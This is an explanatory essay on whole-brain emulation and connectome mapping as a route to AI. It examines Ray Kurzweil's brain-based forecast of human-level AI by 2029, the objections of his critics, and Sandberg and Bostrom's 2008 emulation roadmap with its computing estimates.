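# Whole-brain emulation and brain mapping as a route to AI

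## Background: how a brain could be turned into a computer program

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic method as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan and running it on suitable hardware. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and a fruit fly, and computer models based on those diagrams. But in October 2025, Schons judged in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that none of the models was fully accurate biologically. In 2026, after virtual flies spread on social media, Mineault still wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

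Some forecasters, most prominently Ray Kurzweil, have tied the arrival of human-level AI (AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do) to progress in mapping the brain. Whether they are right depends partly on what a brain map contains and how much else a working model needs.

### Neurons, synapses and learning

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells that raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. In a typical fly or mammal neuron, once the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre (the axon) to its synapses. A synapse is the contact through which one neuron signals to another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres between the two cells. The chemical moves the next cell's voltage towards its threshold at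 an excitatory synapse and away from it at an inhibitory one. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, however, only a few neurons seem to spike at all, and others pass on graded voltages (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

As an animal learns, its synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, and forming memories depends on these changes. Species differ in how much of a brain's wiring reflects the individual animal's past. Different flies' brains look much alike, and Mineault notes that wiring drives much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

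A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* dates the word to 2005, almost twenty years after the first such map. A connectome can be written as a large table, or matrix, A. The entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus or minus sign if researchers know or can guess whether the connection excites or inhibits. Most entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them.

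### Three routes to AI

"AI from the brain" can mean quite different projects, and only one of them strictly needs a connectome.

Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain as a computer program. It requires at least a map of every neuron and synapse. In principle, an engineer with enough detail about the brain's parts, and about how each part responds to its neighbours, should be able to do this without knowing why the brain is wired as it is.

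Alternatively, researchers could learn the brain's principles of operation and build machines that use them, which is usually what people mean by reverse engineering the brain. A connectome can help. Flies, for example, have neurons arranged in a ring that works as a compass. The connections between them make a patch of activity move around the ring as the fly turns. Researchers who understand that circuit can reuse the idea without copying the rest of the fly. But recordings, behavioural experiments and partial wiring diagrams can also reveal principles, so this route does not require a complete map. A digital twin, which is a model fitted to recordings from a particular brain to predict that brain's activity, does not require one either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of proposals, treats the reverse engineering of sensory systems, digital twins and biophysically detailed models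 as separate programmes, and discusses whole-brain connectomes under the last.

The remaining route is to build AI without detailed brain data. A large language model, for example, starts with random numbers for its internal settings, and a training procedure adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares such systems to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and muscles.

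The distinction matters for forecasting because slow brain mapping would also slow the copying of a brain, but the other two routes could still advance.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means one machine reproducing the low-level workings of another. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results.

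They give a strict version of the difference. Suppose a brain has a state x, which changes under inputs I by some rule f and produces outputs O by some rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has a state X and rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this standard is probably too strict for any brain, because brain activity is very plausibly chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. How detailed the match has to be, from spikes down to single molecules, is an open question.

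Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

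Not everyone uses these terms this way. The startup Eon Systems calls its virtual fly a full brain emulation (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*), although the published model behind it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. "Brain simulation" is the safer general term because it covers any computer model that reproduces some aspect of a brain's activity.

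### From living tissue to a running model

Ideally, researchers first record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, for example by filming neurons as they fire or by switching some on and watching the others respond. Then they kill the animal and preserve its brain with chemicals that hold the fine structure in place. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, embed it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

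An electron microscope photographs every slice, and even a fly brain produces a very large collection of images. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, swells the tissue in a polymer so that a light microscope can resolve the details. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron's branches from one slice to the next, while other programs detect synapses. Typical tracing errors are joining two neurons into one, which creates false connections, and cutting a branch short, which loses real ones.

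People have to find and correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron, which adds up to decades of full-time work for a whole fly brain. That is consistent with the 33 person-years that Mineault reports for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents that map, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

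To turn the map into a program that can run, each cell and synapse must be given properties. Some can be inferred from the images. For instance, machine-learning software predicts from a synapse's appearance which neurotransmitter it uses, and the neurotransmitter suggests whether the synapse excites or inhibits. Other properties are assumed. The measured data end at this step, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука on whether a connectome can be run.

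The simplest running models show why. They treat each neuron as a single point with a voltage V that leaks back towards a resting value, and add up the incoming spikes. A bare version of this integrate-and-fire model is:

τ · dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + w · Σ_j A_ij · s_j(t − d)

Here s_j stands for the spikes of neuron j, d for the delay before they take effect, and τ for how slowly the voltage responds. When V_i reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and its voltage resets. Only the synapse counts in A come from the connectome, and even their signs are usually predictions. In the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same τ, resting voltage, threshold and delay, and the researchers found the single constant w by trial and error. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track its ion channels, the pores that carry current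 through the membrane. But Schons estimates that one such neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers that researchers would have to set.

A simulated brain also needs a body, so modellers connect its sensory neurons to a virtual eye, nose or leg and its motor neurons to virtual muscles, then place the brain and body in a physics simulation. The 2024 fly map was awkward for this purpose because it covered only the brain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a male fly map, the largest brain map so far, which also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

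The last step is to compare the simulation with the living animal. Modellers can check whether it predicts recordings that they did not use to build it, and whether the virtual body moves as the real one does. A harder test is to intervene in both the simulation and the animal. If the model predicts that activating a certain neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis, an experimenter can activate the same neuron in a real fly with light, a technique called optogenetics. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest testing memory by training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether its emulation still responds as trained.

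### What a connectome leaves out

The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. Synapses that look alike can differ in strength, and a standard connectome does not record the current each one passes or its delay. Better images might make it possible to estimate strength. Schons cites a study by Holler and colleagues (2021) in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength in part of the mouse cortex, but it is unclear how far this holds in other brain regions and species.

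The properties of each cell are missing too. Two neurons that have the same shape and connect to the same cells can respond differently if they have different ion channels, and electron microscopy shows very little of this molecular detail.

Some signals do not travel through the mapped synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift through tissue and act on cells with no synaptic connection to the sender. Hormones act more widely. Some neurons are also joined by electrical contacts called gap junctions. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* lists these among the signals that electron microscopy fails to characterise, though the original worm map included about 600 of them. The clearest evidence that missing signals matter comes from the worm. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated its neurons with light while imaging the rest of the head, and measured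 how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted because of communication outside the synapses.

An emulation also needs the rules by which the brain learns. A connectome shows where the synapses were when the animal died, but not how experience would have changed them. A model built from it alone would have fixed connections and could not form lasting memories as the animal did.

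Neuroscientists disagree about how damaging all this is. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system, and point to several fly circuits whose function researchers predicted from the wiring and then confirmed by experiment. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* is much more sceptical. It argues that the same circuit can serve different functions, that different circuits can serve the same one, and that behaviour belongs to an animal with a body and a history rather than to a brain. The successful fly predictions seem a good answer to the claim that wiring is uninformative, but they do not show that wiring is enough to emulate a whole brain. "Necessary" in this debate means necessary for understanding or copying a nervous system, not for building AI.

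### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

Four species come up again and again, and the steps between them are large.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the previous animal | Complete connectome of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – | Yes, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | about 460 times | Yes, 2024 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 times | No |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 times | No |

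The worm figure covers the entire nervous system of the hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories study; males have 385 neurons. The number of synapses grows faster than the number of neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues put the worm's total at roughly 10,000 synapses, so the fly has about 5,000 times as many.

The popular figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains. A later study used the same method on five brains from elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion. Given the small samples, he concluded that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for emulation, since the human brain would still have around a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

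A lack of data is a more immediate obstacle than size. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models, even for small animals. Observers can also easily overestimate how much a model owes to the data it does have. One of the virtual flies of 2026 played the video game Beat Saber, but its maker had trained it heavily on a single track, and it made little use of its visual input. Mineault found that in other demonstrations the behavior came from a flexible trained controller and did not depend on the connectome. A moving animal on a screen therefore proves little until we know what brain data the builders had and what they could not have done without it.

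## Ray Kurzweil's forecast that AI would come from studying the brain

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who spent decades working on pattern recognition, including software that reads printed text and recognises speech. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has kept to that date. In Marketplace's *Ray Kurzweil on the surprising simplicity of the human brain* (2013), he recalled a conference poll from around 1999 in which the AI experts' consensus was that such machines were centuries away. By 2013, he said, many people found 2029 reasonable and some thought him pessimistic.

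Kurzweil's fullest account of how studying the brain would lead to AI is chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), on reverse engineering the brain. His argument made the arrival of AI depend heavily on progress in neuroscience. He did not mean that AI must wait for a complete brain map, though people sometimes read him that way.

### The argument of 2005

The chapter's case has four steps:

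1. Computers as powerful as the human brain are necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient. Engineers also need the software of intelligence, by which Kurzweil means how the brain organises its resources and what it holds in them.
2. The brain already runs that software, so engineers can learn its methods by studying it.
3. The tools for scanning and modelling brains are improving exponentially, and working models appear soon after the data they need.
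4. Researchers will therefore be able to model the entire brain in the 2020s, and a machine will reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

Kurzweil's broad idea of human-level intelligence includes musical and artistic ability, creativity, moving through the world and responding appropriately to emotions. He expected a machine to confirm that it had reached this level by passing the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

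Kurzweil's best evidence that engineers could learn from the brain was a model of much of the human auditory system. Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist, built it from studies of particular neuron types and their connections. It ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds. The model was a success for reverse engineering, and it did not require a map of every synapse. But hearing is one of the brain's better understood functions, and Kurzweil called the cerebral cortex, which handles planning and most conscious thought, the least understood part.

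Kurzweil also claimed that models were only slightly behind the data. The roundworm casts doubt on this, because its nervous system was mapped nineteen years before the book came out and there is still no fully accurate model of it.

Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanners, measured by volume, was doubling about every twelve months. The most common kind, functional MRI, could at the time distinguish features one to three millimetres across. If the doubling continued until 2029, twenty-four doublings would shrink the smallest visible volume by a factor of about 17 million and its width by a factor of 256. A scanner that had resolved one millimetre would then resolve about four micrometres, which is fine enough to pick out the body of a typical neuron but more than a hundred times too coarse to show the gap at a synapse.

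So even if the trend had held, scanning from outside the skull would not have shown the brain's wiring by 2029. Kurzweil proposed nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and record the neurons from close up. He thought it conservative to expect the technology during the 2020s, but nobody has built such a machine.

Kurzweil also mentioned the alternative of scanning dead tissue, which is how researchers later mapped the fly brain. He reported that a scanner at Texas A&M University could image an entire mouse brain in a month at a resolution of 250 nanometres. That is still about ten times the width of a synaptic gap.

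### How much computing a brain needs

Kurzweil gave two estimates of the computing power required, and the difference between them shows what he thought AI needed from the brain.

Kurzweil's lower estimate is for functional modelling, which means reproducing what a brain region computes without copying its individual cells and connections. He took three existing estimates of the computing needed to match small parts of the nervous system, then scaled each up to a whole brain.

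| Part of the nervous system | Calculations per second to match it | Scaling | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina (Hans Moravec, a roboticist) | 10^9 | The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much | about 10^14 |
| Locating sounds (Watts) | 10^11 | The regions involved hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons | about 10^14 |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (a University of Texas simulation) | 10^8 | The brain has about 10^11 neurons | about 10^15 |

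To be cautious, he rounded up to 10^16 calculations per second.

The higher estimate is for simulating the neurons themselves, including the complicated interactions inside their branches. Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows 200 signals per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 ≈ 10^16 synaptic events per second

Each event would take about 1,000 calculations, which gives roughly 10^19 calculations per second.

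Kurzweil thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to recreate human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. He estimated that uploading, his word for copying a particular person's brain, including their memories and personality, would take 10^19. His memory estimates were further apart, at 10^13 bits for AI and 10^18 for an upload.

The three scaled-up estimates agree well, but all of them start from senses or motor skills, and the rest of the brain may not be as easy to summarise. Kurzweil argued that such errors hardly matter when computing power grows exponentially. He calculated that if his figure were a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years, and that even a millionfold error would add only about fifteen.

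This defence works for hardware, where the missing quantity is a number of calculations, but not if researchers have the computing power and still do not know what to compute. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020 and allowed roughly another decade for the software, so his 2029 date depends on the software being ready on time.

### What Kurzweil did and did not claim

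There are two claims here that people easily confuse:

- **The strong claim:** human-level AI has to wait for a detailed map of the brain.
- **The weak claim:** studying the brain is the most promising way to find the software for human-level AI, and researchers only need enough detail to learn its principles.

Kurzweil called learning from the brain's blueprint the "most compelling scenario" for mastering the software of intelligence, which leaves room for other scenarios. He also wrote that engineers would not have to copy every connection, because each region is highly repetitive. They would only need to scan a region well enough to understand its basic pattern, then combine that pattern with knowledge of how each type of neuron behaves.

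Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, about a decade before the end of the 2030s, his conservative date for uploading a person. He also doubted that copying a brain without understanding it would work in practice, because nobody would know which molecular details mattered until they had a tested theory of how the brain works.

Kurzweil repeated in 2010 that the real objective was to understand the brain's principle of operation, not necessarily to build a grand simulation. According to one report of a talk he gave that year, he also said that reverse engineering the brain was not strictly necessary for AI. In 2011 he denied having proposed to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson quotes that denial in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, and explains that someone who expects rapid progress in understanding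 the brain has little reason to copy it blindly. Hanson expected understanding to come slowly, so he thought blind copying was the more likely route.

The weak claim is still a real prediction that could turn out wrong. Kurzweil knew that most AI research in 2005 did not follow the brain, which he attributed to researchers having lacked the tools to see how the brain works. He expected technology to move towards imitating nature as the tools improved, and engineers to combine the brain's principles with methods from other AI research by the 2020s. He also expected brain scans to provide much of the missing software, and this is the part of the forecast that needs good evidence.

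### The genome argument

Kurzweil was optimistic partly because he thought the brain's design might be much simpler than the finished brain. He estimated that describing an adult brain down to its connections would take about 10^18 bits. The genome that guides its growth contains far less information. Its roughly three billion base pairs carry two bits each, or about 800 million bytes in total. Because much of the sequence is repetitive, he estimated in *The Singularity Is Near* that compression would reduce it to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word.

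Kurzweil made the argument more specific at the Singularity Summit conference in 2010. According to Gizmodo's *Reverse engineering of human brain likely by 2020*, a reprint of a Wired report, he put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and attributed half of it to the brain, which left 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The date in the headline was wrong, because Kurzweil had said two decades, not one.

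The biologist PZ Myers responded angrily in a post that Gizmodo reprinted as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools, along with regulatory switches that let cells react to their surroundings, but not the brain's design. A brain takes shape as enormous numbers of cells interact, and biologists understand only a small fraction of those interactions.

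Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain by reading DNA. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain reuses its parts. The cerebellum repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

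Myers was not satisfied, and argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, because later interactions keep adding complexity. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He also objected to treating the repeated modules as identical. The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex share a common plan, but each has its own shape and connections, and the genome does not specify those differences.

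The neurologist Steven Novella took Myers's side on this point in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. The environment therefore contributes to the brain's design as well as filling it with memories.

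Both sides were partly right, and information theory helps to separate the issues. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. If a brain grows from a genome, according to the rules of chemistry, in a particular environment and with some random variation, then:

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(rules) + K(environment) + K(chance) + a small constant

Interactions that follow from the genome and the rules add no information to this total, however intricate the result. Myers overstated his case on this point, and his comparison to a processor is poor because people write a processor's software separately and then load it. But environmental signals and chance do add information, so Kurzweil's limit covers only what the genome contributes.

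A short description may also be useless to an engineer. The genome is compact partly because it relies on a living cell that can already fold proteins and divide. Kurzweil considered this machinery and thought that including it would not change the order of magnitude of the description's length. Even if he was right, running the description directly would mean simulating the growth of an embryo. A million lines of ordinary code might not be able to do the same job, and someone would still have to find the right million lines.

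The genome argument still supports a modest but useful point: AI engineers need not specify an adult's knowledge item by item, because evolution did not. They might instead write a fairly small program that learns. Kurzweil accepted that such a program would need training, saying in 2010 that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. Today's language models fit this description quite well, since most of what they can do comes from training data. But the genome argument gives no reason to think that the learning program has to come from the brain, and no indication of when anyone will find it.

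### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the timetable more directly in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review*. They disputed Kurzweil's forecast that in 2045 people will multiply their intelligence enormously by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Like Kurzweil, they held that AI needs the right software as well as powerful hardware. They saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of the three was likely to succeed by 2045.

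They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding the brain. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance makes the next one harder. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes at length a passage in which they contrast the brain with a computer and its billions of identical transistors. Evolution, they wrote, has precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job.

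They did not think scanning would get around the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because an engineer would also have to know how the parts work together. This is a good objection to the idea that a connectome is already a working model, but a weaker one to Kurzweil, who agreed that researchers would have to understand how neurons behave.

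Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, since Allen's essay cited only an article from 2001. Kurzweil's main answer to the complexity brake, already in the book, was that a higher-level description is often simpler than a lower-level one. A single insulin-producing cell in the pancreas is very complicated, but a model of how the pancreas regulates insulin can leave out most of that detail. An artificial pancreas measures glucose and releases insulin without simulating any cells. He thought brain regions would be similar, and gave Watts's model of hearing as one example.

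The genome argument is also strongest here. The compressed genome holds less than 10^9 bits, while Kurzweil estimates that the brain has about 10^14 connections. That is less than one bit for every 100,000 connections, so evolution cannot have specified them individually. Most must come from general rules, chance and experience. "Precisely shaped" is too strong if it refers to individual connections, but it could be true of cell types and larger circuits.

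But the pancreas is a favourable example, because physiologists already knew what it was for and could discard the details that did not affect blood sugar. For much of the cortex, nobody can yet say precisely what a given region computes, so it is hard to know which details are safe to discard. Kurzweil showed that simple high-level models exist for some parts of the brain, but not that researchers would find them for the rest by the 2020s.

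Neither side measured much. AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves gave too little support for their claims about the speed of progress, and that settling the matter would require comparable measures for brain science and AI. Myers had made the same complaint about Kurzweil, who gave no figure for how much neuroscientists knew or still had to learn.

Fifteen years after the essay, neuroscientists have not produced the general account of human thought that Kurzweil expected in this decade, which is roughly what Allen and Greaves predicted. But they were much too pessimistic about building AI from scratch. They thought that AI research was not improving exponentially and that the complexity brake would hold it back too, but difficulty in understanding the brain slows AI only if AI needs that understanding. Matt Ridley noted in a column on one of Kurzweil's later books that Allen had also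 dismissed Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, because its knowledge was brittle and confined to its domain. That was a reasonable description of Watson, but it did not hold for later AI systems.

### Seven doublings

Kurzweil's favourite reply to people who think progress is too slow is the Human Genome Project. As he tells it, the project had sequenced only 1 percent of the genome about halfway through its schedule, and critics concluded that it would take centuries. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, so the project was only seven doublings from completion, and it finished ahead of schedule.

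More generally, if researchers have completed a fraction p of a task and the total doubles every T years, the time left is:

T × log₂(1/p)

Repeated doubling explains why Kurzweil was so relaxed about small beginnings. If the true starting point is a thousandth of a percent instead of 1 percent, it is a thousand times smaller, but reaching the goal takes only about ten more doublings.

However, the formula requires a value for p. For the genome, researchers could divide the number of base pairs they had read by the total. Nobody knows what fraction of the brain's principles scientists understood in 2005, and there is no good unit for measuring it. Myers raised this objection, and Kurzweil had no real answer to it. He could show that scanners and databases were improving, but doubling the size of a database does not necessarily double scientists' understanding of the brain.

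Novella also argued that the brain may become harder to understand as researchers go deeper, whereas the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to sequence as the first. He pointed to speech recognition, Kurzweil's speciality, where each gain in accuracy had been more difficult than the last. He imagined a task in which each additional 1 percent is ten times as hard as the one before. If researchers' tools double in power every year, they take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful. Each 1 percent then takes 3.3 years, and going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes about 330 years instead of seven.

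Novella's figures were only symbolic, and his example looks weaker now than in 2010 because speech recognition has improved enormously since then. But the calculation shows that exponential growth in tools does not guarantee exponential progress on a problem, because the difficulty of the problem can grow just as fast.

The genome analogy fits mapping a brain better than understanding one. Researchers can count the neurons they have traced and measure whether mapping has kept up a steady doubling, and the next cubic millimetre of tissue is probably about as hard to map as the last. The analogy is weakest for finding principles, which Kurzweil's route to AI depended on.

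### The same date by another route

Kurzweil has been consistent about the year. In the 2005 dialogue *So what is the singularity*, he wrote that machines would match human intelligence within 25 years. He told an interviewer in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) that he had always said 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps both 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and concludes that everything is on schedule.

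His explanation of AI's progress has changed more. The introduction to the 2024 book credits "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data" for breakthroughs that came sooner than experts expected, such as writing essays, passing bar exams and mastering the board game Go. The book also attributes much of the recent progress to neural networks with many layers. He still forecasts nanobots, but now mainly to connect people's brains to computers, and they did not supply the software for GPT-4 or Gemini, two of the language models he cites as evidence.

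Kurzweil's forecast has some support, because neural networks were originally modelled on the brain. His 2005 book traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a simplified model of the neuron. He also correctly expected AI to rely on systems that organise themselves through learning. But the idea of neural networks was more than sixty years old when he wrote, and it owed nothing to the scanning tools whose growth he was plotting. The book also describes backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts the connections in an artificial network to reduce its errors. Developers went on to train today's AI successfully with this procedure, even though the book notes that real brains do not appear to work that way.

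Kurzweil's hardware forecast has a mixed record too. Supercomputers reached 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, as he had predicted, but cheap computers improved more slowly than he predicted. In 2005 he wrote that a personal computer could do more than 10^9 calculations per second, and he projected 10^16 by 2025, or by around 2020 with specialised chips and idle machines on the internet. That required an increase of up to ten million times. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is a doubling roughly every year and a half, but it leaves a thousand-dollar machine hundreds of times short of the target if the two sets of figures are comparable. AI companies made up the difference by spending vastly more than a thousand dollars.

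Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could still come true for reasons he did not give. If it does, he will deserve much credit for taking the growth of computing seriously when other experts were talking about centuries. A broader version of his argument would also look sound: once enough computing power is available, somebody will probably find software that makes good use of it.

The brain plays no part in that broader argument, though. Kurzweil got from about 2020 to 2029 by allowing a decade for brain research to produce the software. If the software came from somewhere else, AI arriving on time would not confirm his view of neuroscience.

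## The 2008 roadmap for copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom made the most detailed case for trying to copy a brain without first understanding it, which Kurzweil doubted anyone could usefully do. Their 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

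The roadmap assumes that engineers can copy a brain if they know its parts and how each responds to the others, even if they don't know what any patch of cortex is for. Suppose the brain uses synchronised waves of activity to tie an object's colour and shape together. A model with the right neurons and connections would produce those waves even if nobody on the project had realised they mattered.

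Sandberg and Bostrom disagreed with Kurzweil less than it seems. They accepted that researchers would need good models of neurons and synapses, and enough knowledge of normal brain activity to notice when an emulation went wrong. Kurzweil agreed about the neurons, but he also expected functional models of each brain region, which the roadmap leaves out.

Trying to copy a brain without understanding it makes progress easier to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom complained that AI research had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". For emulation, they could list the missing abilities: scanning a whole brain, turning the scan into a model and running it. Researchers would first combine these on a very small nervous system, then move on to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. Computers would improve anyway because so many industries pay for them. Large-scale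 scanning and scan interpretation had few other customers, so their progress was harder to predict.

Sandberg and Bostrom named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. They also thought that if scientists came to understand the brain, engineers could probably use that knowledge to build AI.

### Eleven levels of detail

The difficulty of emulation depends mostly on how much detail the model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. A level 1 model represents information abstractly, as older AI programs did, while a level 11 model follows quantum interactions between molecules. From level 4 onwards, each model includes everything in the one before it and adds more detail.

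The table gives the roadmap's estimates for running one human brain in real time. The last column compares them with LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine leads the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers with 2.198 × 10^18 calculations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | LineShines needed |
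|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract modules | no estimate | no estimate | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | no estimate | 0.00003 | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | Spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 4.5 million |
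| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 45 million |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 450 million |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | 450 billion |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate | – |

Emulations further down the table require less understanding of how the brain works, but more data and computing power. Scientists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but they know much less about what whole brain areas compute.

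In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected emulation to work between levels 4 and 6. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing the differences between individual brains, since a coarser model averages over neurons. But he suspected a full emulation would need at least level 6, because ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of synapses all contribute to what a neuron computes. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but later ones could use level 4 or 5 once researchers knew which details mattered.

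For levels 4 to 6, the participants agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometres wide or less, so a microscope has to resolve roughly 5 nanometres to follow them. Such a scan would show the wiring, but researchers would have to infer the chemistry in a level 5 or 6 model from the shapes of cells and synapses. The roadmap lists whether they can do this as one of its main uncertainties.

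### What the computers of 2026 could run

By the roadmap's figures, LineShine is already fast enough for level 4, but the estimate seems to contain an error. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, with 10 calculations per connection at each of 1,000 time steps per second. That makes 10^19 calculations per second, not 10^18. By the corrected figure, LineShine would be four or five times too slow. It might do better with less exact arithmetic, since it reached 7.92 × 10^18 calculations per second that way, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

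AI companies have larger machines that do not appear in the ranking. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated in 2025 that xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), could in theory exceed 10^20 low-precision calculations per second. Simulations about the size of a human brain also exist. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that runs on LineShine at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, and cites an earlier model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Neither team had a map of a human brain's wiring. Computing speed is therefore no longer a good reason to think a level 4 emulation is impossible.

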